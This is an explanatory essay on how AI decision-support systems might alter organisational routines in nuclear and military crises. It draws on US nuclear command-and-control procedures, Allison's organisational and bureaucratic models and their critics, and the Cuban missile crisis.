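# How AI advisors could change organisational routines in nuclear and military crises

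## How a crisis decision is made, and where an AI advisor would enter

Governments respond to military and nuclear crises through organisations they built beforehand. Analysts, watch officers, planners and commanders collect and judge reports, pass some of them upward, write the plans a leader chooses from, and carry out the leader's order. Most of this work follows organisational routines, which are repeated, learned patterns for handling a type of task. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a routine written down in advance for a given situation. An AI advisor is an AI system that filters information, assesses a situation or recommends action, while a person formally makes the decision. Officials often call it a "decision-support system".

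In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the political scientist Graham Allison gave the classic reason to look at routines as well as leaders. He set out three models for explaining what a government does. The rational actor model treats the government as if it were one person, choosing the action that best serves its goals. An analyst explains a blockade or a missile deployment by finding the goal behind it. The organisational process model treats the same event as the output of large organisations following existing procedures, so the analyst asks which organisation and which procedure produced each part. The bureaucratic politics model treats the event as the result of bargaining among officials who share power and want different things, and the analyst looks for the players, their influence and their misunderstandings.

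### From the sensor to the launch crew

American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the best documented example of a crisis organisation. It consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support the decision and transmit orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Public knowledge of it comes from official descriptions, a few released documents and the recollections of former officials. No president has ever used it to order a strike in response to an attack, so how it would work under real pressure is partly conjecture.

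Detection starts with infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the data then goes to three command centres: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear operations; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can pick up an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch.

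A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom-of-information law, shows what an SOP for this step looks like. Hayes (2026) cautions in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides the work into detection (picking a launch out of noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (separating threatening launches from harmless ones) and notification (sending the result to command centres). Under the instruction, crews can adjust the rate of false reports but never bring it to zero, and the setting differs between missiles. Theatre warning, which serves forces within reach of shorter-range missiles, accepts more false reports in return for speed. Strategic warning can lead to a nuclear decision and leaves "little room for error".

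The SOP even prescribes what theatre units say when they report a launch. The crew that sees the launch opens a voice conference, gives its call sign, tells listeners to stand by for a missile launch report, names the country of origin and then polls the listeners one by one. If a listener doesn't answer, the crew says "Nothing Heard" and moves on. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a data message, which guards against accidental alarms, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis.

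Assessment means judging whether the detected event is an attack. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, staff first correlate the sensor reports with intelligence, then check them against automated displays and by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD then judges whether the information about an attack on North America is valid. The governing rule, called dual phenomenology, is that an attack warning should be confirmed by two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar.

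Dual phenomenology is a well-known rule, but how strictly it applies is less clear. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. But Knight-Boyle points out that a president short of time might order a launch before the ground radars have contributed any data, and Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the President. The rule therefore improves the assessment of a threat but does not determine the decision that follows.

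Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officers first bring in advisers to confirm what is happening, then increasingly senior people, and finally the President. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the President immediately. Hays describes a series of conferences, each with its own script: the first assesses the warning, the next coordinates a response, and the last oversees the transmission of orders. This process involves information filtering, which is the selection, condensing and ranking of reports on their way up to a decision maker. Officers would tell the President what seems to be coming and how confident they are, rather than present satellite traces to study.

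Option generation, or drawing up the courses of action a leader chooses from, happens mostly in peacetime. Presidential guidance passes through the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President's senior military adviser, to planners who select targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is the "black book", which a military aide keeps near the President. Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision, and one of Bill Clinton's aides compared the simplified version to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

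A president may also wait, or ask for an option that isn't in the book. People with planning experience told Knight-Boyle that STRATCOM can devise a new strike with a few weapons relatively quickly, but that in a crisis there would be no time to devise one with hundreds. Lawyers and planning teams at STRATCOM, the Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Staff would still have to review any new strike. Kehler used to run exercises on scenarios outside the planning guidance. He traced the surprise of 11 September 2001 partly to "a comfort in planning for things that we thought were going to happen".

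Execution leaves the least room for judgement. Only the President can order a nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes more often than to refusal. The President proves his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. Each squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five two-officer crews, which "vote" to launch by turning keys; two votes are enough. Land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

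Other nuclear states organise these decisions differently. India has a political council under the prime minister, supported by an executive council. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if all communications fail. China's NC3 is simpler, and Saltini and colleagues argue that it can adopt new technology faster because it has less Cold War hardware. Applying findings about the American chain to these states would require further evidence.

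### Ten minutes or two weeks

A long-range missile launched from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about half that time. Detection, assessment, conferences and the transmission of any order must all fit within that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts therefore estimate the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

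The estimate applies to launch on warning, in which a government fires before the incoming warheads land to avoid losing its missiles or its command system. A president can also wait to retaliate, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea may well survive an attack. Hays notes that Washington deliberately keeps it unclear whether its plans lean towards firing on warning, firing after the first detonations or riding out the whole attack.

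Many crises would move more slowly. A conventional war could escalate over weeks, or a president could consider using nuclear weapons first, with no enemy missile in the air. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, John Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, contrasts launch-on-warning cases measured in minutes with others in which leaders have days or weeks. Allison (1969), in the journal version of *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, counts thirteen days of danger in that crisis.

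Different routines matter most at each speed. A leader with ten minutes to decide relies on sensors, alert thresholds and strike options designed long before, because there is no time for a second intelligence estimate or a large new plan. In two weeks, agencies can revise their estimates, planners can redraft plans, allies can object, and the Joint Chiefs can move forces through graduated alert levels that tighten procedures at each stage. An AI advisor would therefore probably affect the fast case mainly through automated assessment and plans prepared in peacetime, and the slow case through the everyday paperwork of staffs. This is an inference from the procedures, and nobody has observed it.

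### What an AI advisor could do at each step

Computers already do much of this work. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that characterise threats from raw sensor data, systems that track the readiness of nuclear forces, software that shows commanders options and their consequences, and programs that compose launch messages once a human has decided. An AI advisor would therefore join a chain that has long been partly automated. Two kinds of AI could play this role.

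A prediction system learns patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. Given a set of sensor readings, it might return a category and a probability, such as "ballistic missile, 90 per cent". A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, stress that an LLM predicts which symbol is likely to come next, so its false statements arise from the same process as its true ones. They conclude that such a model does not seek the truth. Their point concerns the mechanism, however, and only testing can show how often a particular model is right about a particular task.

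A prediction system answers a question fixed by its designers, whereas an LLM will attempt almost any written task a staff officer gives it. Engineers can score the prediction system's answers against launches whose nature they know, though not against a real nuclear attack on the United States, since there has never been one. An LLM's mistakes are harder to spot because they can be written as fluently as the rest of its output.

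Prediction systems are well suited to sorting sensor data during detection and assessment. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine readings from many sensors, separate warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. An LLM could summarise reports between assessment and briefing, where people now decide which details a superior needs. During option generation, an AI tool could draft strike plans and re-rank them as intelligence changes. Lack of time now keeps new plans small, and faster drafting would ease that limit unless legal review remained the bottleneck.

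An AI advisor could also help in the discussion before a decision. It could play the adversary's government, so that staff can see how that government might interpret a move and respond, or it could argue against a plan by looking for the assumption most likely to fail. Both tasks take time, so they suit a slow crisis or a peacetime exercise better than a ten-minute conference. An advisor would have very little to do during execution, when crews authenticate orders and carry them out. AI might help route messages through damaged networks, but that is communication rather than advice.

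An AI advisor can affect nuclear decisions from outside NC3. Shanahan describes image-recognition models in conventional intelligence and LLMs that help staffs with mission analysis, and warns that their output can enter nuclear assessments without anyone telling the leader that AI contributed. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration had already begun. They relied on statements by STRATCOM's commander and on agreements between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which do research and do not run the warning chain. The evidence for indirect influence is therefore stronger than the evidence for direct integration.

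### Advice and the authority to launch

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways in which AI could enter a decision to use force. A state could delegate the decision to a machine that calculates a response and carries it out, for example in an automated reply to a cyber attack. Or a system could give predictions and recommendations to people who make the final decision. Only the second kind of system is an AI advisor. Official US policy forbids full delegation of nuclear decisions by requiring a human in the loop, which means that a person must take part in a decision before the action follows.

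The people who advise on a nuclear launch are already separate from the person who can order one. General John Hyten told Congress that as STRATCOM commander his job would be to give advice, while the authority to order a launch lay with the President. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command". An AI advisor would also be in the chain of communication.

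That position carries more influence than its lack of authority implies. Warning software that dismisses a report as noise narrows what the President can consider, as does a planning tool that offers three strikes but omits the option of waiting. This can happen even if neither system can launch a weapon and a human stays in the loop throughout. A rule against machine launch authority therefore leaves open which of the routines that prepare and carry out the leader's decision will change, and whether they will change for better or worse.

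## What organisational theory says about crisis behaviour

Judging how an AI advisor might alter the routines behind a leader's decision requires an account of why organisations rely on routines and how routines affect a leader's choices. Organisational theory offers several conflicting accounts. Most grew out of research on firms, budgets and public agencies, so applying them to nuclear crises relies on analogy and a small number of historical cases.

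### Limited attention and the uses of routine

Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) argues that nobody can be fully rational, which would mean listing every alternative, working out where each one leads and picking the best. There are too many alternatives and too many facts to gather about each. Simon's term for this is "bounded rationality", meaning that people try to choose sensibly but have limited time, knowledge and attention. So they "satisfice", or take the first option that meets their standard of good enough. For example, a transport officer who needs a port for a brigade takes the first one that can load the ships by Friday, though there may be a better one further down the coast.

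Organisations ease the limits of individual thinking by splitting a large problem among specialists, who work on its parts at the same time, and by drilling people until they can respond without thinking. A fire crew that lays its hoses out of habit can attend to whatever is unusual about the fire. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, stress that Simon saw routine chiefly as a help, whereas Allison later wrote about it mostly as a hindrance.

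When a routine fails, people search for an alternative. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, describes this search as usually narrow. People look first near the symptom, then near what they are already doing. For example, technicians who get strange readings from a radar check the radar and adjust its settings long before anyone asks whether the whole warning concept is at fault. This local search takes little effort and often works, but it is bad at finding causes that lie in another department.

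March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) adds the most important idea for information filtering, uncertainty absorption, which happens when somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. Suppose an analyst has four blurred photographs and two contradictory intercepts, and judges that an enemy brigade has probably left its barracks. The analyst's section chief writes that the brigade has deployed. The minister's morning summary then lists the deployment as one of several signs of an attack. Nobody has lied, and each person had a good reason to shorten the text, but the minister does not see the evidence and cannot tell from the summary that the analyst was unsure.

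Some filtering is unavoidable, since a leader who read every report would have no time to decide. But it moves influence down the hierarchy. A superior who can't see the evidence can only trust or distrust the person who summarised it, so the official who first turned ambiguous reports into a finding has already made part of the decision. Staff can limit this influence by including the doubts about the evidence when they cut ten reports to two.

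### Model II: governments as collections of routines

Allison applied these ideas to foreign policy in the organisational process model, which he called Model II. No single agency can watch the whole world, so governments divide problems among agencies and give each one the power to act on its share. Each problem gets closer attention, but the public gives up some discretion, because the agency now decides much of what it notices and how it responds. Over time the agency's outlook narrows because it recruits similar people, hears from the same sources, and answers to the same allies and interest groups.

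On this account, an agency's real goals are mostly limits it must not breach, and the most important limits concern its budget and staff numbers. These limits often conflict. Agencies seldom resolve the conflict. Instead, they deal with one problem at a time, and the subunit closest to each problem handles it according to its own priorities.

Hundreds of people need standard operating procedures (SOPs) to act together reliably. Allison uses "program" to mean a rehearsed cluster of SOPs that produces a particular action, such as fighting an enemy unit or answering an embassy's cable. An agency's "repertoire" is its list of programs. He compares a program to a play in American football. Eleven players can't each do what they think best once the ball moves, so the quarterback calls a play they have all practised. The list of plays is short, and players can't substantially change a play while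 they are running it.

An organisation's repertoire therefore determines which options leaders actually have. China's leaders could choose to enter the Korean War in 1950 only because they had armies equipped and trained to fight in Korea and able to get there. Repertoires also reflect the situations an agency expects. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command built aircraft and trained pilots to fight enemy aircraft, and kept preparing for that scenario even though limited wars such as Vietnam more often required close support of ground troops.

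Allison's forecasting rule is that an organisation will behave tomorrow much as it behaves today. Budgets move by small steps from last year's figures, and projects outlive their usefulness. Franklin Roosevelt said that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which ends up just as it was before. Allison allows for larger changes after a dramatic failure, during a long budget squeeze, or when a leader who wants change has extra money to spend. Leaders can also decide which agency runs which program, and where, but they can rarely make an agency perform well at something it has never practised.

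Allison accepts that appropriate standard operating procedures give better results on average than treating every case afresh. But they work less well in unusual cases, and crises tend to be unusual.

### The mobilisation plans of 1914

In *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, Levy (1986) analysed how military routines can contribute to war. Bendor and Hammond place the article among works that take rigidity as the main lesson of Model II. The danger of rigidity is easiest to see in a mobilisation plan that depends on railway timetables. Altering the plan halfway could leave an army scattered and without supplies, so commanders resist any change. The enemy sees the trains moving and starts its own mobilisation. Political leaders, who may learn the details only then, look for a limited option and find that nobody has prepared one.

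July 1914 is the standard test case. On 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II ordered a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals objected that they had no workable plan for it and that it would disrupt a general mobilisation later. The next day he ordered the general mobilisation. Allison writes that the Tsar had only two options, full mobilisation and none, and that he would have known he was choosing war if he had understood what full mobilisation set off. This slightly simplifies the history, because the Tsar could order a limited step even though his army could not readily carry it out.

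On 1 August 1914, a misleading telegram from London persuaded Kaiser Wilhelm II that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. His staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern campaign in 1913. After the war, General von Staab, who had run the railway section, published a book arguing that the railways could have carried most of the army east in about two weeks. If Staab was right, the Kaiser lost this option partly because Moltke wrongly told him it was impossible.

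Other evidence weakens the claim that mobilisation timetables caused the war in 1914. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that statesmen generally understood that mobilisation meant war, so their own plans did not take them by surprise. German leaders had also promised Austria-Hungary their support early in July, knowing that a wider war might follow. The German plan was rigid because the General Staff believed that it had to beat France before Russia was ready, a strategic reason that fits the rational actor model. The plans narrowed leaders' choices and left less time to make them, but it is much harder to show that they would have caused a war among governments determined to avoid one.

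### Model III: bargaining among officials

In Model II, leaders only partly control the organisations beneath them. The bureaucratic politics model, or Model III, is about the leaders themselves. Allison describes them as players in a game, each with a position, such as secretary of state, general or budget official. The position brings duties, information and a staff who expect their chief to defend them. The model's best-known sentence is "Where you stand depends on where you sit." In a dispute over the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the aircraft a bad gamble with national security, while the civilian head of the Air Force praised what a single B-36 could destroy with an atomic bomb.

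Besides their position, players in the model bring what Allison calls "baggage": their temperament, old commitments and debts to friends. Their power depends on formal authority, expertise and outside support, on their skill in using these advantages, and on what other players believe about both. "Action channels" are the regular paths by which a government handles a type of issue. A channel determines who joins the discussion, at what point and with what advantages, and which department will carry out the resulting action. Whoever controls the channel therefore has an advantage before anyone argues about the substance.

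Officials then bargain, and the outcome may be something none of them wanted. Allison argues that an adviser who sounds unsure loses to one who sounds certain, so officials who favour an option by only 51 to 49 argue as if the choice were clear. Bargaining can therefore remove doubt from advice, as condensing a report does. Lower officials draft most of the options and compete for their superiors' attention.

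The 1971 book *Essence of Decision* expanded the article, and a new edition with the historian Philip Zelikow followed in 1999. According to Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the new edition renamed Model II "organizational behavior" and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

### Simple rules and complex behaviour

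Bendor and Hammond made the most thorough attack on the logic of the models. They grant that people in organisations follow simple rules. They deny that organisations must therefore behave in simple and predictable ways, and they support the point with a piece of arithmetic. Take a number between 0 and 1 and apply the same rule again and again:

next value = 3.7 × current value × (1 − current value)

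Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, then 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913. The values never settle, even though the rule has no random element. An agency whose next decision depended on its last one in this way would look erratic to outsiders.

Organisational behaviour can also be complex for more ordinary reasons. A fixed rule for disaster relief produces varied behaviour because disasters vary. Chess has only six kinds of piece and a handful of moves, yet players will never exhaust its possible games, and a navy has far more kinds of parts to combine. Large rulebooks contain conflicting rules, so an observer who knows every rule may still fail to predict which one an official will apply.

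This seriously weakens the claim that tomorrow will look like today, but weakens the claim about options less. Bendor and Hammond present their examples as a theoretical argument and do not say that any actual agency follows these rules. Allison offered his propositions as tendencies that hold "more or less". Recombining procedures also takes time, so a naval staff with several days can put familiar manoeuvres together in new ways, but a president with ten minutes cannot.

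A related criticism is that Allison compares real organisations with an imaginary government that knows and considers everything, which makes them look clumsy. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States would have gathered intelligence or run a blockade in 1962 if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot. The choice of comparison also matters when assessing an AI advisor, because a staff with an AI summariser may do badly compared with one that has perfect information and still do better than the same staff without the summariser.

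### How much a president can override

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that the bureaucratic models obscure the president's power. Presidents appoint and dismiss the heads of agencies, influence their budgets and decide who gets a hearing. Agencies make policy on their own only when the president isn't paying attention, and what presidents pay attention to reflects their values. Officials also did not always take the positions that their agencies' interests would predict. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy, while the Secretary of State defended the military's prerogatives. Krasner also thought the models posed a danger to democracy, because voters can't sensibly punish a politician for the actions of a bureaucracy that no one can control.

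David Welch similarly concluded in 1992 that leaders can override organisational routines and that an official's post is a poor guide to their views. Hoyt (2000) counts Welch's article and Bendor and Hammond's among the high-profile critiques that appeared before the 1999 edition.

Allison had already addressed the point about position by saying that "baggage" modifies the influence of an official's office. But if personality, friendship and old quarrels can all explain an official's stand, almost any stand fits Model III. Bendor and Hammond call the model "an analytical kitchen sink" for this reason.

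The reply on presidential power is stronger, and Krasner supplies part of it. He concedes that a president may have to accept options in a short crisis that he could amend in a longer one. He also finds Allison more convincing on how organisations carry out decisions than on how leaders reach them. To override a routine, a president needs to know that it exists and have attention to spare for it, and both the knowledge and the attention are scarcest when missiles may be in the air.

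Bendor and Hammond also ask why a president would bargain with officials he can dismiss. The officials may have allies in Congress, or they may know more than he does about whether a problem exists, what would solve it, or how the agency is carrying out his order. But this knowledge gives them the most influence when the president does not know he lacks it. They do not bargain then, because an open attempt would warn him that something was wrong. If this is right, filtering information affects a leader's decision less visibly than bargaining does, and is harder for a president to correct.

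Krasner also assumed that appointees share the president's outlook, which would make advisers matter little. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, tested this on records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used the biographies of 1,134 participants to estimate how ready each was to favour force. Groups dominated by hawks were associated with more conflictual decisions, even after accounting for the president's own leanings, and the advisers did not simply mirror the president. This is evidence against explaining decisions by the president alone, but it doesn't support the idea that advisers' positions depend on the offices they hold, because what mattered was the adviser's own outlook. Because the data are observational, some unmeasured feature of the crises could still explain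 part of the pattern.

### What position does change

Robert Schub, one of the researchers on that project, asked separately in his own 2022 study whether an adviser's agency affects the policy he favours and whether it affects the information he supplies. He identified 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration, on which a president and his advisers considered using force. He assembled 382 documents, consisting of memoranda sent to the president and transcripts of meetings the president attended. They contained 5,404 statements by 176 speakers.

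Schub first sorted 475 passages by hand into military ones, about the quality, number and location of forces, and political ones, about the adversary's domestic politics, its resolve, or the difficulty of turning a victory into a settlement. He then trained a computer program to recognise which words distinguished the two classes and used it to sort the rest. On passages held back from its training, the program matched his sorting 88 per cent of the time. To measure expressed doubt, he counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable" from an existing dictionary. He judged from his reading which side, the State Department or the Pentagon's civilians, had proposed the more aggressive policy in each crisis.

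An adviser's department predicted almost nothing about the policy they favoured. The Pentagon's civilians were more aggressive in 30 per cent of cases and the State Department in 25 per cent, with no real difference in the rest. But an adviser's department was related to the information they gave. State Department advice was about 60 per cent more likely than other agencies' advice to be mainly political. That estimate lost its statistical significance when Schub compared agencies only within the same crisis, but the result for a finer measure of political content held up in every version of the analysis. The clearest contrast was with the Pentagon, whose advice was mainly political in 21 per cent of cases, compared with more than twice that share for the State Department.

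State Department officials also expressed more doubt. Words of uncertainty made up 5.6 per cent of their text against 5.0 per cent elsewhere, or about one extra word in every 170. The difference was larger when each side kept to its speciality. Schub attributes this partly to political facts about an enemy being harder to observe than tanks and airfields, and partly to specialists being more aware of what they do not know. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, Pentagon officials compared air strikes with mining harbours, while diplomats discussed how Moscow and Pyongyang would react.

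The study is the best quantitative evidence in this literature on how an official's position affects their advice, but it bears on uncertainty absorption only indirectly. Every statement in it had already reached the president, so it can't show how much doubt staffs had removed beforehand. A count of hedging words also measures vocabulary, and a cautious official may hedge about well-established facts. Schub didn't measure what presidents did with the advice either. He does show that leaving an agency out of the discussion removes a kind of information, and possibly a warning about how little anyone knows.

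### Whether redundancy and training make organisations safe

Routines also exist to prevent disasters, but researchers disagree about how well they can do so. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so small failures can combine in patterns that nobody foresaw and operators can't understand at the time. The systems are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another quickly, with little slack for stopping or improvising. Perrow doubted that any organisation could give operators the freedom to use their judgement, which complexity requires, while also keeping the strict central control that tight coupling requires.

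Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few serious failures, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. In what became known as high reliability theory, they attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and a culture in which authority passes to whoever knows most at the moment. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.

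Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more close calls than the optimists would expect. One involved a bomber that the Air Force kept flying near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a safeguard, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission, which was carrying nuclear weapons, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base, the Air Force might have lost contact with the radar and, at the same time, lost the aircraft meant to explain why.

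The Berkeley researchers replied that they had described the conditions under which organisations do well and had never promised freedom from accidents. They could add that Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can always attribute a long safe record to luck. Both theories are consistent with the fact that no accidental nuclear war has happened.

Part of the dispute is about whether safeguards fail independently. Bendor and Hammond illustrate the case for redundancy with the Navy's Polaris missile programme, in which several teams worked separately on the same component. If each team has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* teams succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With three teams at even odds, at least one succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. The same reasoning applies to catching errors. Three checkers who each miss one error in ten will all miss only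 one in a thousand, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if one error in twenty is of a kind that every checker misses, about one in twenty gets through, and a fourth checker makes hardly any difference. Sagan later added that people check less carefully when they assume somebody else will catch the mistake.

### Propositions that evidence could test

Together, these theories and the objections to them lead to a few predictions that are specific enough to be proved wrong. The applications to AI are inferences, because none of the theories was written with AI advisors in mind.

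- In a crisis, units mostly do what they have rehearsed. An AI advisor that recommends an unrehearsed action will therefore change the discussion more than it changes what units do. Units that promptly and competently carried out a new kind of operation would count against this.
- Expressed doubt shrinks as reports move up a hierarchy, even when the evidence stays the same. Researchers could test this by comparing successive drafts, with and without an AI system writing the summaries.
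- The less time a leader has, the closer the available options lie to existing plans. Faster drafting by an AI advisor widens the real choice only if forces can execute the new options.
- An adviser's agency predicts the information he brings better than the policy he favours. If every agency relied on the same AI summaries, the differences in information should narrow.
- Officials compete to control the channels through which advice reaches a leader. Once leaders rely on an AI advisor, agencies should start to compete over its data, its settings and who may present its output.
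- An additional check improves safety only to the extent that its errors are independent of the others. An AI advisor trained on the same reports that its human colleagues read should catch fewer of their mistakes than its accuracy alone would suggest.

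## The Cuban missile crisis as a test of the theory

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed a launch site there on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy spent most of the following week discussing the discovery in secret with advisers known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine". Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

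Allison built his models around this crisis, but in the 1960s he had to work mainly from memoirs, journalism and congressional testimony. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the early accounts showed a heroic president forcing the Soviets to back down. Historians have since gained access to Kennedy's secret tapes of ExComm meetings, American intelligence files and a set of Soviet military documents that Moscow declassified in May 2022. The newer evidence supports some of Allison's organisational explanations and contradicts others.

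### Intelligence reports and the missing photographs

On 19 September 1962 the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. According to Allison, their agencies already had several clues that it would. Shipping analysts had noticed two Soviet freighters with very large hatches riding high in the water, which suggested a bulky but light cargo. Fidel Castro's private pilot had boasted after a night of drinking that Cuba had atomic weapons. A CIA agent had seen the rear of a large missile on 12 September.

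Few of these clues reached the estimators in a usable form. Details of the freighters went into a catalogue of shipping intelligence, and experts who knew the Soviets were short of ships saw nothing odd in them. The pilot's boast went to a centre in Florida that took about two weeks to check refugees' stories, and the agent's sighting took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. The staff had good reason to be sceptical of such reports. The CIA's file of reports about missiles in Cuba for 1959 was five inches thick, though the Soviet Union had not yet sent Cuba any arms.

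Allison concluded that the agencies found the missiles when their normal routines allowed them to. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) draws on files released decades later and puts more of the blame for the delay on Kennedy's senior advisers. On 29 August a U-2 had found Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba, of the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. The next day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and on 9 September China shot one down. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted to avoid another incident. On 10 September he and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, got the CIA's acting director to split the one remaining long flight over Cuba that month into four cautious ones. Two stayed over international waters, and two crossed only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. None covered the west, where missile equipment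 arrived near San Cristóbal about a week later.

A CIA operating rule then made the gap longer. Because approvals were hard to get, the agency cancelled any U-2 mission if forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud. With four flights to complete instead of one, in the hurricane season, the schedule stretched into October. Neither Rusk nor Bundy seems to have foreseen this delay. Leaders decided to cut the flights, but a routine they had not considered roughly determined how long the gap would last.

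By late August the CIA was leaving raw reports on the Cuban build-up out of its government-wide publications unless photo interpreters had corroborated them. Kennedy made this practice official with an instruction on 1 September. A report of missiles in western Cuba therefore could not circulate widely without a photograph to support it, and nobody was photographing western Cuba after 10 September.

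The CIA's director, John McCone, had warned since August that nuclear missiles were coming. But colleagues thought he was too hard-line, and he had weakened his case by proposing a staged attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. His reasoning was also partly wrong. He thought the anti-aircraft missiles were there to stop U-2 surveillance, whereas Soviet planners wanted them to protect the nuclear missiles from bombing. He spent most of September on his honeymoon in France and did not learn how much the U-2 flights had been cut back until he returned.

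A low-ranking agent's report of "very secret and important work" near San Cristóbal finally gave the U-2s a target. It matched two refugees' accounts of large missiles heading west from Havana. CIA officers feared that the White House would dismiss the report as the product of a politicised agency, so in late September they gave it to a colonel in the Defense Intelligence Agency, who requested a U-2 flight through his own chain of command. As the bureaucratic politics model would predict, it mattered which agency presented the evidence.

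Holland's chronology corrects Allison's account, in which officials decided on 4 October to photograph western Cuba and then lost ten days while the CIA and the Air Force argued over who would fly. On 4 October, officials only agreed in principle that the restrictions could not continue, and commissioned a study of alternatives to the U-2. They approved a single flight over the west on 9 October. The remaining five days went on bad weather and on training an Air Force pilot to fly the CIA's more powerful aircraft. The argument over pilots therefore delayed the flight by a few days at most, while the decision of 10 September delayed it by nearly a month. Memoranda and flight tracks document this sequence well, although much of the colourful dialogue comes from a CIA photo analyst's later book.

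The filtering problem persisted despite the photographs. Kennedy kept asking where the nuclear warheads were, and the CIA could never tell him for certain. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* describes a bunker south of Havana that analysts thought stored conventional munitions. On 27 October they reported "No apparent change" and mentioned the vines on the fence. Soviet sources later revealed that the bunker held nuclear warheads for short-range missiles, which could have destroyed an American invasion force.

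An AI advisor with access to every report might have matched the agent's coordinates to the refugees' stories sooner. But it could not have supplied photographs that leaders had chosen not to take. If it ranked sources by past accuracy, it would also have put Cuban refugees near the bottom.

### Why the Soviet sites were easy to recognise

Soviet sources show that Allison's explanation of the exposed missile sites in Cuba is only partly right. In his 1971 book, he attributed the exposure to organisational routine: Soviet crews did not camouflage the sites in Cuba because they did not camouflage their sites at home. Heitchue (2022) still gives this explanation.

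The sites followed a standard layout. Viktor Yesin went to Cuba as a young lieutenant with a missile regiment and later became chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Yesin (2013) explains that crews had to place the launch equipment in a straight line to raise the missiles upright. CIA analysts recognised the line because U-2s had photographed similar sites in the Soviet Union until 1960.

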